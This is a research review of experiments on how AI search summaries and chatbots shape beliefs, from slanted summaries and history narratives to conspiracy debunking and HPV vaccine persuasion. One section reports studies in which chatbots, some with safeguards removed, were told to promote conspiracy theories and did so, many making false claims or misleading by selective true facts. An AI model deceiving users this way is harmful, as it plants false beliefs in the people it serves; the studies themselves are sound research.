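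The summaries also reduce how much people read elsewhere. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery cite a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users more satisfied. A similar experiment could also measure beliefs by hiding the summaries from half the users and later asking everyone the same factual questions.

Chatbots have moved towards search more slowly. According to Shopifreaks' *Google's AI Overviews now appear in 43% of searches* (2026), only 6.8% of US desktop queries to ChatGPT produced an answer with citations in May 2026, although that share had grown more than fivefold in a year.

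### A one-sided summary among balanced results

The largest experiment on how these summaries affect opinions used made-up search pages. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, recruited 2,004 US adults and showed each of them a results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a given topic had the same 12 results, in random order. Four described health benefits, four described harms and four were neutral.

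About a fifth of the participants saw only these results. The others also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, either at the top of the page or in the middle. The researchers told the model to write only about the benefits or only about the harms, using only the 12 results. One summary on raw milk listed its supposed advantages for digestion, allergies and the immune system, and did not mention infection.

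Participants then rated the product or practice on three 6-point scales, such as one from harmful to beneficial, and the researchers averaged the three ratings into one attitude score. Participants also rated how likely they were to use it and how much they supported a policy on it. The intervals below were calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Slant of the summary | Shift in points, compared with no summary (95% confidence interval) | Cohen's d |
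|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Benefits | 0.38 (0.20 to 0.55) | 0.25 |
| Attitude | Harms | −0.40 (−0.58 to −0.22) | −0.27 |
| Intention | Benefits | 0.15 (−0.05 to 0.34) | 0.09 |
| Intention | Harms | −0.35 (−0.54 to −0.15) | −0.21 |
| Policy support | Benefits | 0.06 (−0.12 to 0.24) | 0.04 |
| Policy support | Harms | −0.34 (−0.52 to −0.16) | −0.23 |

The policy statements favoured restrictions, such as limits on selling raw milk, so the researchers presumably reversed those scores so that a lower number meant more support for restrictions.

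There is strong evidence that AI summaries change attitudes. Two groups who saw identical search results ended up with attitudes about half a standard deviation apart because their summaries had opposite slants. That is close to the gap Leung and Urminsky found between people who typed opposite queries about gas prices.

Xu, Dash and colleagues also conclude that the summaries changed intentions and policy support, but the evidence is clear only for the summaries about harms. They tested both slants together, and such a test can be significant when only one slant has an effect. When they compared the two effects directly, the difference in size was not significant for any of the three outcomes, so the study doesn't establish that warnings work better than praise.

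#### Top or middle of the page

A summary at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than the same summary in the middle. The difference was 0.26 points for summaries about harms and 0.15 for summaries about benefits, but only the harms difference was significant on its own. If the table's figures are simple averages of the two positions, a summary about harms lowered attitudes by about 0.53 points at the top and about half that, 0.27, in the middle. Position had no significant effect on intentions or policy support.

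They attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first thing one reads. A simpler explanation is that fewer people read the middle of a page. Participants spent about as long on pages with a summary as on pages without one, despite the 100 extra words, so they probably read less of everything else. In that case, a summary at the top would have both added one-sided text and replaced some of the balanced material.

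#### Trust in AI

People who trusted AI more were more easily persuaded by the summaries about benefits. Each extra point of trust on a 6-point scale added 0.25 points to the shift in attitude, a large amount compared with the average shift of 0.38. The researchers detected no shift among people who rated their trust below about 3.4. With the summaries about harms, trust made no clear difference to attitudes, but people who trusted AI more changed their intentions and policy support more.

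This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because participants rated their trust in AI after seeing the page. Finding the summary convincing may have led some of them to report more trust.

#### How far this applies to real summaries

Participants in the experiment didn't type queries and couldn't click on results. They usually finished the whole study, including the questions, in under five minutes. People who search because they want to know something might read further and be less affected by the summary, or they might stop there, as many Google users seem to.

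The experiment also didn't test a one-sided summary written by a person. Any 100-word text in favour of raw milk might have had the same effect, so the result shows that a slanted summary in that position can influence readers more than it shows anything specific to AI.

More importantly, Google doesn't instruct its model to describe only one side. A slanted query such as "raw milk benefits" might still produce a summary much like the ones in this experiment, but it is unclear how often that happens. The table is therefore best read as an estimate of the effect a one-sided summary can have when one appears.

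### Slanted answers about ranked-choice voting

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), a preregistered experiment, tested a similar idea with a less familiar subject, ranked-choice voting. Under this system, people rank the candidates, and votes for the weakest candidate pass to the next choice on each ballot. Researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions of an AI-supported search, which gave information either for or against ranked-choice voting, in either a neutral or a highly sycophantic tone.

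The slant of the information strongly affected attitudes to ranked-choice voting, and sycophancy had a smaller, separate effect. Both effects were weaker among people who already knew about the system. All four groups used AI, so the experiment can't establish whether a slanted AI answer changes attitudes more than equally slanted links would. Any difference between the two slants also combines shifts in opposite directions, as in the experiments with opposite queries.

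People with more prior trust in AI were less influenced by the slanted information, the reverse of the result on health topics. Those who held the "machine heuristic", a belief that machines are more objective or accurate than people, were more influenced. These two attitudes overlap, so if the researchers analysed them together, the trust result may reflect only the part of trust that the machine heuristic didn't explain. The two experiments may also have asked about trust at different points. Until someone measures trust the same way in both settings, there is no good basis for saying that people who trust AI are easier to sway.

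### The same history from GPT-4o and Wikipedia

In both of these experiments, the researchers chose the slant of the summaries. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) also tested AI-generated text for which nobody had requested a slant. In the study, 1,912 Americans read about two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

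Each person read either Wikipedia's account of both events or one of three versions by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they gave it a set of liberal or conservative survey answers to adopt as its own opinions. All the versions were factually accurate. Afterwards, participants gave their views on related questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

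| Text | Average opinion | Cohen's d compared with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default version moved opinions half as far as the deliberately liberal one. An effect of 0.14 is small, but it matches the gain in knowledge from doing research in the UK trial. In this study, even the comparison group had read about the events.

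The default result is less certain than the liberal one. With about 480 people per group, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.27, so it only just excludes zero. Shu and colleagues found no significant effect of the default version among liberal, moderate or conservative readers when they analyzed each group separately, and their Bayesian analysis gave moderate support for no effect in each. Those findings are hard to reconcile with an overall effect, which requires an effect in at least one of the groups. The liberal version, by contrast, moved all three groups by about 0.2 points. The conservative version had a significant effect only on conservative readers.

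It is also unclear which text changed people's opinions. Every group read something, so the gap could mean that GPT-4o's account made people more liberal, that Wikipedia's made them more conservative, or both. The experiment shows that opinions depend on which of two accurate accounts someone reads.

The researchers chose these events because few people know much about them. Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that he had half expected to find no effect, and that there would probably have been none for a famous event such as the September 11 attacks. That fits the ranked-choice experiment and partly fits the health experiment, where the summaries about benefits had more effect on people less familiar with the topic. Karell also called the effects modest and said they might add up over many uses, but nobody has tested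 this.

#### What the readers remembered

People also learned more facts from the AI versions. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on learning. In the first, 193 people read about the Seattle strike in a text by GPT-4o or in one adapted from a University of Washington blog post. The second was probably the experiment on opinions, since it had the same design and sample size. In both, readers of the AI text scored 0.48 standard deviations higher on a short quiz.

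In the first experiment, GPT-4o had an unfair advantage because the researchers had given it the quiz questions and answers and told it to cover them. The news chatbot in Jaidka and Furniturewala's experiment had a similar advantage. The second experiment is more convincing because the researchers edited the Wikipedia articles to about the same length as the AI texts and used only questions that every version answered. Telling people that a machine had written the text made no significant difference.

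The most likely reason is that the AI texts were easier to read. Their sentences tended to be shorter, and the texts scored better on two standard readability measures. But each event had only one text of each kind, so the advantage may depend on those particular texts. People also took the quiz immediately after reading, so the advantage may not last. BallotBot's advantage was gone a week later, when its users had to answer from memory.

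This result is compatible with Melumad and Yun's finding that people learned less deeply from an AI summary than from web links, because the comparisons differ. Everyone in the history experiments read one finished text, so neither group had to choose sources and put them together. A well-written AI text can be better than an encyclopedia article for remembering facts and still teach people less than their own research would.

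Readers of the liberal and conservative versions also scored higher on the quiz than the Wikipedia readers. So people can learn more facts from a text while also adopting more of its slant, a possibility that the UK team's analysis of persuasive chatbots did not rule out.

### False claims put to chatbots and search engines

All of these experiments used texts that researchers had prepared. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested how real tools respond to false claims. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes the test. NewsGuard's researchers wrote 30 questions that assumed false stories spread by China, Iran or Russia were true. For example, one question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR put each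 question to six chatbots and four search engines.

| Tool | Answers or pages | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 180 | 12 (7%) |
| Search results, first page | 120 | 18 (15%) |
| AI summaries on those pages | 62 | between 10 and 30 |

The range in the last row comes from two findings. The summaries failed more often than the ordinary links, but they still debunked a majority of the claims. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and were mostly wrong, so an average across companies is not much use to someone who uses only one search engine.

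The first two rows use different definitions of failure. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the false story, but a results page failed only if all its relevant links gave false information. A page with one accurate article among several false ones passed, even though a person might open only the false ones. The chatbots' lead could therefore be larger in practice than in the table.

But the 7% figure makes the chatbots look more reliable than they were, because many other answers didn't debunk the claim either but weren't counted as failures. The chatbots actively debunked the claims only about three-quarters of the time. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), another NewsGuard audit from the same month, found that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 24% of the time. That is about the same as the share of answers in NPR's test that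 did not debunk the claim.

Google objected that such questions are rare. Few people ask why Ukraine bombed a monastery, so this is a fair point about how often people will get a bad answer. It matters less for comparing the tools, because ordinary search did badly on new false stories in the experiments by Aslett and colleagues. The chatbots may also owe some of their success to human fact-checkers. Abu-Fadel cites research by Morgan Wack and others in which models were tested on false stories with little credible coverage. The models rejected 93% of those that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the rest.

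Correct answers can still come with bad sourcing. Meta's chatbot attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, but the claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery audited Google's summaries and found that the cited sites were more credible on average than the links on the same page, but the cited pages didn't support 11% of the summaries' factual claims. Most of those claims were missing from the pages and may have been true, but about 4% of all claims conflicted with at least one source. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of Google's answers to health questions, reports that people rarely check a summary against its sources, so few readers will notice these problems.

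NPR and NewsGuard tested the tools' answers but did not measure anyone's beliefs. A correction helps only if the person reads and accepts it, and someone who asks why Ukraine bombed a monastery may already believe that it did. To learn whether the chatbots' better answers lead to more accurate beliefs, researchers would have to randomly assign people to ask the same 30 questions of a chatbot, a search engine with AI summaries, or a search engine without them, then ask what they believe.

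## Conspiracy beliefs: a debunking dialogue against a fact sheet

A correction from a chatbot can change the mind of someone who already believes a false story. The best-known evidence comes from experiments on conspiracy theories, and many claims about chatbots' persuasiveness are based on them. Most of these experiments compared the debunking chat with a chat about something unrelated, but a few also compared it with reading about the theory.

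### The 20% result

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into one sentence, which the person rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Some participants then had a debunking dialogue of about eight minutes with the model, which had been given their reasons and tried to refute them. The others chatted with the same model about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs.

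Belief fell by about 20% after the debunking dialogue. In the first experiment, it fell by 16.8 points more than after an irrelevant chat (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7), and in the second by 12.3 points more (10.1 to 14.7). The researchers followed up with people from the first experiment after ten days and two months, and found no significant change in belief since the conversation ended.

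The 20% figure, which Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024) also reported, is the fall in the average rating, such as from 80 to 64, not the share of people who gave up their theory. In the first experiment, 27% of people ended the debunking dialogue below the midpoint of the scale, against 2% after an irrelevant chat. The 20% is also the whole fall after the debunking dialogue, without subtracting the fall in the comparison group. In the second experiment, belief fell by 19% after the debunking dialogue and by 3% after the irrelevant chat.

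The standardised effects, 1.15 and 0.79, are much larger than those from the search trials, partly because the researchers excluded anyone who rated their theory below 50. That left a standard deviation of only about 15 points, and dividing by a small standard deviation makes the standardised effect larger.

An irrelevant chat is an easy comparison to beat, so the experiments can't show whether a good article would have worked just as well.

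### A list of facts after two shootings

Costello, Rabb and three co-authors ran two experiments for *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, and in both they added a group that read a fact sheet. They ran the first in July 2024, within eleven days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and analysed data from 472 people who suspected a conspiracy. They ran the second in September 2025, about a week after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and analysed data from 1,042. They preregistered the main analyses only for the second.

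The researchers assigned half the participants to a debunking dialogue and a quarter to each of the other conditions:

- **Debunking dialogue:** at least five exchanges with Google's Gemini, which had instructions to persuade people to stop believing conspiracy theories about the event.
- **Fact list:** 15 pieces of information about the shooting, with news sources, after a short note on separating speculation from fact.
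- **Irrelevant chat:** at least five exchanges with Gemini about whether cats or dogs make better companions.

Each participant rated their own theory, as in the 2024 experiments, and answered three questions that were the same for everyone. The last column of the table is the difference between the two published effects.

| Measure (0–100) | Event | Dialogue against irrelevant chat | Dialogue against fact list | Fact list against irrelevant chat |
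|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in own theory | Trump | −6.95 | −5.60 | −1.35 |
| | Kirk | −7.48 | −6.48 | −1.00 |
| Belief in a cover-up or conspiracy | Trump | −6.96 | −3.20 | −3.76 |
| | Kirk | −7.46 | −5.92 | −1.54 |
| Belief in hidden factors | Trump | −7.56 | −4.50 | −3.06 |
| | Kirk | −7.64 | −6.23 | −1.41 |
| Trust in the official explanation | Trump | 2.43 | −0.08 | 2.51 |
| | Kirk | 5.13 | 2.20 | 2.93 |

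The dialogue clearly lowered people's belief in their own theories more than the list did. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 1.5 to 9.7 points in the Trump experiment and 3.4 to 9.5 in the Kirk experiment, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) of 0.32 and 0.35. The list lowered belief by only about a point, or 13% to 19% of the dialogue's effect. That estimate is uncertain by roughly three or four points either way, so the list may have had no effect.

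The list did better on some of the shared questions. In the Trump experiment, it had more than half the dialogue's effect on belief in a cover-up, and the dialogue's advantage just missed statistical significance. It also produced more than half the dialogue's gain in trust after the Kirk shooting. One likely reason is that a chatbot can argue against the specific theory a person has described, while a list written in advance can't, so the dialogue should have its largest advantage on people's ratings of their own theories. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the list had little effect on either general question about Kirk.

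### How the list differed from the dialogue

The debunking dialogues lasted 6.9 minutes on average. Each list was under 500 words, which most adults can read in about two minutes. People in a dialogue also had to write at least five messages about the shooting, while people with the list only had to read. Some of the dialogue's advantage could therefore come from people spending longer on the subject and having to put their reasons into words.

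The two groups also didn't get quite the same information. In the Trump experiment, the model's system prompt said that there was no evidence that anyone had staged the attack and that several rumours about the shooter's identity were false. The list described the shooter, the victims and the investigation but didn't mention the staging theory.

The Kirk experiment is the better test because the facts in the system prompt were nearly word for word those in the list, although the model could also check facts on the web. But the model was instructed to "make the strongest case you can", while the list gave facts without arguing from them. Readers learned that the suspect's father urged him to surrender, but had to work out for themselves why that counts against a cover-up. The experiments therefore compared a persuasive conversation with a news summary, rather than conversation with writing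 in general.

Facts may also have mattered less than usual in the Trump dialogues, because so little was known. The researchers had GPT-4o sort the chatbot's sentences by type of argument. The chatbot relied on facts and reasoning in a smaller share of its sentences than in earlier dialogues about older theories, and it more often urged caution while the investigation continued, asked the person questions or recommended credible sources. A chatbot can point out that an unexplained motive isn't evidence of a plot, which a bare list of facts doesn't do.

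Gemini's responses in 34 of the Kirk conversations also included a serious error, the claim that nobody had murdered Kirk. The model's training had ended before the shooting. The researchers kept these conversations in their main analysis, but excluding them made little difference to the immediate effects.

#### People who quit

More people quit during the debunking dialogue than in the other conditions. In the Trump experiment, 32 people left during the dialogue, compared with three during the irrelevant chat and none in the list group. In the Kirk experiment, the numbers were 28, 12 and three. If those who left were the people most annoyed by the chatbot, the results would overstate how persuasive it was.

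To account for this, the researchers calculated the effects in the table as if everyone who quit had kept their original belief. They also tried a more pessimistic calculation, which removes the most extreme results from the group that lost fewer people until both groups have lost the same share. The dialogue's advantage over the list remained clear in the Kirk experiment, but not in the smaller Trump experiment.

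#### Lower belief and accurate belief

In the days after an event, believing less in a conspiracy isn't always more accurate. One question was how far people thought there were "hidden or undisclosed factors" behind the assassination attempt on Trump. Investigators had not yet established a motive, so a person could reasonably have agreed without believing in any plot. A fall in belief that the attack was staged is easier to count as a gain in accuracy.

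### What did not change, and what lasted

Trust in the official explanation of the Trump shooting did not rise detectably, perhaps because there was little official explanation. The Kirk dialogue had no effect on support for political violence, which averaged at most 12 out of 100 in every group and so had little room to fall.

The follow-up results were mixed. They were also about different beliefs from the ones the chatbot had argued against, so they can't show how long the original effect lasted.

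Two months after the first attempt on Trump, the police caught a gunman hiding near him, and the researchers surveyed 270 of the original believers about the new incident. The debunking group had about half the odds of believing that only a powerful few would ever know the truth (odds ratio 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.84).

About a month after the Kirk experiment, 872 people answered questions about a shooting at a church in Michigan. The debunking group's belief in a conspiracy there was only half a point lower, with an interval from 3.3 points lower to 2.4 points higher. Their belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but this difference was no longer significant after adjusting for who had returned for the follow-up. In both follow-ups, the researchers compared the debunking group with the list and irrelevant-chat groups combined, so these results don't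 show whether the effects of a dialogue last longer than those of a list.

In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues did ask about the same theory again. In January 2025, they recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory. Some had a debunking dialogue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some chatted with it about working from home, and some read a short statement, with no supporting argument, that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

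The dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the irrelevant chat and by 9.3 points more than the statement. The statement therefore lowered belief by almost 4 points more than the irrelevant chat, even though it gave no reasons. Its readers could guess what the researchers wanted as easily as the people in the dialogue could, so a demand effect probably explains less than half of the dialogue's effect.

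About a month later, 896 people returned, and the researchers estimate that 49% of the original effect remained. In the debunking group, average belief had fallen from 82.3 to 67.4 during the experiment and had risen only to 70.3 by the follow-up. The gap between the groups narrowed mostly because belief in the comparison group had drifted down too. The effect was less durable than the two-month result from 2024, but half of a 13-point effect is still a lot for a few minutes of conversation.

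### Which part of the dialogue matters

A debunking dialogue combines evidence, a friendly tone, a machine that may seem neutral, and a chance to object. In its first experiment, *Just the Facts* tested the standard dialogue and seven variations, each with one change, on 1,290 people who believed a conspiracy theory.

| Version | Average fall in belief | Difference from the standard version (95% credible interval) |
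|---|---|---|
| Standard dialogue | 10.9 | |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | 0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| Model told to keep its answers short | 13.8 | 2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| People told it was a debate | 11.9 | 0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
| People told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
| Rated statement left out the person's own evidence | 13.3 | 2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) |
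| Belief rated before the person set out their evidence | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) |
| Model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |

Only the last version, which excluded evidence, did clearly worse, with belief falling about a third as much. The model told more stories and appealed more to empathy. It averaged 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The instruction removed facts, sources and logical argument together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

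The amount of text seems to matter less. The model told to be brief wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made about a third fewer factual claims, but belief fell at least as much. The version told to inform, which is the closest to an ordinary chatbot, reduced belief as much as the one told to persuade. But its instructions still asked for counterarguments, which a person asking a neutral question might not get.

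Tone and framing may still have an effect despite the similar results. Each comparison could reliably detect only a difference of at least six or seven points, which is more than half of the standard dialogue's effect. A friendly tone could therefore add two or three points without the experiment detecting it.

#### One written message

The second experiment in *Just the Facts* is the most useful for interpreting the fact list. The researchers assigned 903 people to a dialogue with GPT-5.2, a single message from the same model, or an irrelevant chat. The single message addressed each person's theory and their reasons for believing it, but they couldn't reply.

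Belief fell by 14.6 points after the dialogue, 11.8 after the message and 1.4 after the irrelevant chat. After adjusting for people's starting beliefs, the researchers estimate that the message had 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a credible interval from 58% to 101%. Conversation may add to the effect, but most of it occurs without conversation.

So the written format probably isn't why the fact list after the shootings did badly. Unlike the list, the tailored message argued against the theory and answered the particular person's reasons for believing it, and either difference could explain the gap. The theories also differed, since many people in *Just the Facts* named old ones with far more evidence against them.

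Researchers could test how much tailoring matters by comparing the message with a well-written general article against the same theory. The article may well fall short, because believers in the same theory often have different reasons. Rabb and colleagues sorted the claims that people made in support of six antisemitic theories. Depending on the theory, 31% to 60% of the claims were each made by only one participant. A general article can't answer all of those, and a reader whose main reason is missing may stay unconvinced. A general text may be enough where people share the same few concerns, as in a vaccination trial where official written material did as well as a chatbot.

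Approaches other than counterevidence may also work. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* (Meyer, Enders and colleagues, 2024) tested a chatbot that prompted people to think about the uncertainties in their conspiracy theory. People who used it also became less convinced.

### Presenting the chatbot as a person

People might accept a correction from a chatbot because they think a machine is politically neutral. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. They told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, but GPT-4o wrote all the replies.

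Belief in conspiracy theories fell by an average of 10 points, and the label made no significant difference. Belief in other poorly supported claims, such as pseudoscience, fell by 5 points. The deception only partly worked. In the expert group, 45% of people wrote about their partner as a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The researchers still found no difference after excluding people who suspected an AI.

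A more recent experiment had a different result. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) asked people who believed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory to debate it with Claude Sonnet 4. Compared with an irrelevant chat, the debate reduced belief by 7.9 points more when the researchers labeled the chatbot as an AI, and by 13.8 points more when they presented it as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

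The 5.9-point gap may be too large, because the researchers excluded 87 people from the human-label group (about a third of it, judging from the published statistics) who doubted that they were talking to a person. People who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade, and the researchers made no matching exclusion from the AI-label group. Including the 87 would cut the gap to about 1.7 points if their beliefs had not changed at all, or to about 4 points if they had changed as much as the AI-label group's.

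The two experiments had different results on whether a human label makes the dialogue more persuasive, but neither found that people are more easily persuaded when they know they are talking to a machine. That fits the evidence from *Just the Facts* that the arguments matter most. People who trust AI more change their beliefs somewhat more, but even those with low trust changed theirs by about 11 points across three pooled experiments.

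### Chatbots told to promote a conspiracy theory

If chatbots persuade people with what look like relevant facts, they might also persuade people of something false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers then assigned each person a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory.

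The researchers allowed the model to lie in most of the experiments, but in the third they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
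| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Most of the models could raise belief about as much as they lowered it. The experiments had no comparison group, so these effects are changes in belief from before the chat to after it. The researchers relied instead on earlier experiments in which belief hardly changed after an irrelevant chat. That is reasonable for effects this large, but the participants in the earlier experiments were believers, and people who are unsure may give less stable answers.

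Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it nearly two-thirds less effective at promoting a conspiracy theory but barely affected its debunking. The drop was partly because it refused to promote the theory, or ended up arguing against it, in about 15% of conversations. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of its usual effect, even though few of its claims were false. It could mislead people by choosing true facts that sounded suspicious and leaving out the context. The paper's title is a little too optimistic, because the instruction only reduces the problem.

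GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to promote the theory and argued against it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. The other models in the same experiment usually followed the instruction, and 41% to 89% of their claims were false. How much a chatbot can mislead people therefore depends heavily on which model it uses.

The effect could be reversed, at least straight away. After the first experiment, the chatbot told people that it had misled them and refuted its own false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. People misled outside an experiment may never get such a correction.

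In the fourth experiment, people also wrote mock social media posts about their theory before and after the conversation. The share who would publicly post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after a debunking dialogue. After a chatbot had argued for the theory, the share rose by no more than 9 points with any model, even though belief had often risen by 20 points.

### No comparison with web search

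No published trial appears to have compared a debunking dialogue with an open web search. The 20% result doesn't show how the two compare, because its comparison group didn't look anything up. Reading a fact sheet also differs from searching the web, because people who search can look for answers to their own doubts.

The result of such a trial would probably depend on how old the theory is. Detailed rebuttals of the claim that NASA faked the moon landings are easy to find, and someone who wonders why the flag seemed to wave can search for exactly that. Search therefore has some of the advantage of a tailored message. For a theory about a shooting a few days ago, searching might do worse than the fact list. Aslett and colleagues found that searching raised belief in false news stories, and that searching for a false story's own wording often brought up unreliable sites.

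People searching the web can also avoid the rebuttals, while the chatbot in a debunking dialogue kept returning to the evidence against the participant's theory. A fair trial would also need a group using an ordinary chatbot, since people rarely ask a chatbot to talk them out of something. If the debunking chatbot changed beliefs more than search did but the ordinary one did not, the debunking instructions would be a better explanation for the difference than the conversation itself.

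Chatbots and web search may also become harder to separate. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggested in 2024 that search engines could answer conspiracy-related queries with AI summaries of accurate information and invite the user to respond. Many results pages now include AI summaries, so researchers running the trial today would have to decide whether the search group should see them.

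## Vaccination: a chatbot against official health material

The debunking dialogues worked better than a fact sheet, but researchers had written that sheet soon after a shooting, and it listed facts without building an argument from them. Health agencies have had years to learn what worries parents about vaccines and to write pages that answer those worries, so a chatbot that promotes a vaccine is being compared with stronger written material.

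The main trials are about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancers. The World Health Organization recommends the vaccine for girls aged 9 to 14, so parents usually make the decision.

### Three minutes with GPT-4o or a government page

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the UK. Each had a child who was old enough for the HPV vaccine but had not had it, or whose vaccination status the parent didn't know. Parents rated how likely they were to vaccinate the child within 12 months, from 0 to 100, and the average was 27.4. In a second survey, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups:

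- Parents in the no-message group went straight to the final questions.
- A second group spent at least three minutes with material from their own country's health agency.
- A third group chatted for at least three minutes with GPT-4o in its default style.
- A fourth group had the same chat with a version of GPT-4o that used a conversational tone and wrote no more than three sentences at a time.

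The researchers instructed both chatbots to encourage vaccination and gave them each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026) reports the gain from the government material in points. The other two gains in the table can be calculated from the published effect sizes and differences.

| Group | Immediate gain over no message (points out of 100) | Cohen's d (95% confidence interval) |
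|---|---|---|
| Government material | 13.48 | 0.53 (0.36 to 0.70) |
| Default chatbot | about 12 | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) |
| Conversational chatbot | about 8.4 | 0.33 (0.17 to 0.49) |

Both chatbots and the government page raised parents' intentions to vaccinate, and neither chatbot did better than the page. The default chatbot was about a point behind the page, with a rough interval from 5.5 points worse to 3 points better. This is good evidence against a large advantage for the default chatbot, but it doesn't prove that the two are equal. The conversational chatbot was 5.05 points behind the page, and that gap is probably real.

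One possible reason is that the conversational chatbot gave parents less information. It wrote an average of 373 words per conversation, compared with 821 for the default chatbot and 589 to 680 in the government material. But in *Just the Facts*, a chatbot that kept its answers short reduced conspiracy beliefs at least as much as the standard one, so shorter answers aren't always less persuasive.

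Some of the gain over no message could be a demand effect, meaning that participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. To make this less likely, the researchers collected the first ratings in a separate, earlier survey. A demand effect is less likely to explain the difference between the chatbot and the page, since both openly favoured the vaccine.

### Why equal time makes the test stricter

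In the experiments on the two shootings, the debunking dialogue took much longer than reading the fact list, which may explain part of its advantage. Sehgal and colleagues set the same three-minute minimum for the page and the chatbots, about as long as an adult needs to read the page once. According to Scheffler, parents still spent longer with the chatbots than with the page, which favoured the chatbots.

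The same design may make the government page look more useful than it would be in ordinary life. Sehgal told Scheffler that hesitant parents might or might not choose to spend a full three minutes on such a page, and that chatbots are more interactive. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 20 in 100 parents would read the page properly and 50 in 100 would finish a chat. The page's 13.5-point gain would then raise the average by 2.7 points, and the conversational chatbot's 8.4-point gain would raise it by 4.2. The trial measured the effect of each one on people who used it, but a health agency also needs to know how many people would use it.

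A few minutes may also be too short for conversation to have an advantage. Parents typed only 63 words on average, which left them little room to raise a second worry or object to an answer.

### Other chatbots against written text

A larger trial, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent*, had a similar result. In October 2025, it recruited 7,368 Americans who had unvaccinated children or no children yet and rated their intention to vaccinate below 75 out of 100. Participants had a persuasive chat with GPT-4 Turbo, read a brochure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or chatted about something unrelated.

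| Intention to vaccinate | Gain from dialogue (points) | Gain from brochure (points) | Difference (rough 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sons | 9.73 | 8.04 | 1.7 (−1.3 to 4.7) |
| Daughters | 7.72 | 5.51 | 2.2 (−0.6 to 5.0) |

The dialogue did slightly better this time, but neither difference was statistically significant. The trial can't rule out an advantage of nearly 5 points, which would be more than half the brochure's own effect. The dialogue was also more likely to produce large gains, such as those of more than 30 points, but the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data. If another trial confirms this, a chatbot might help a minority of parents a great deal while adding little to the average.

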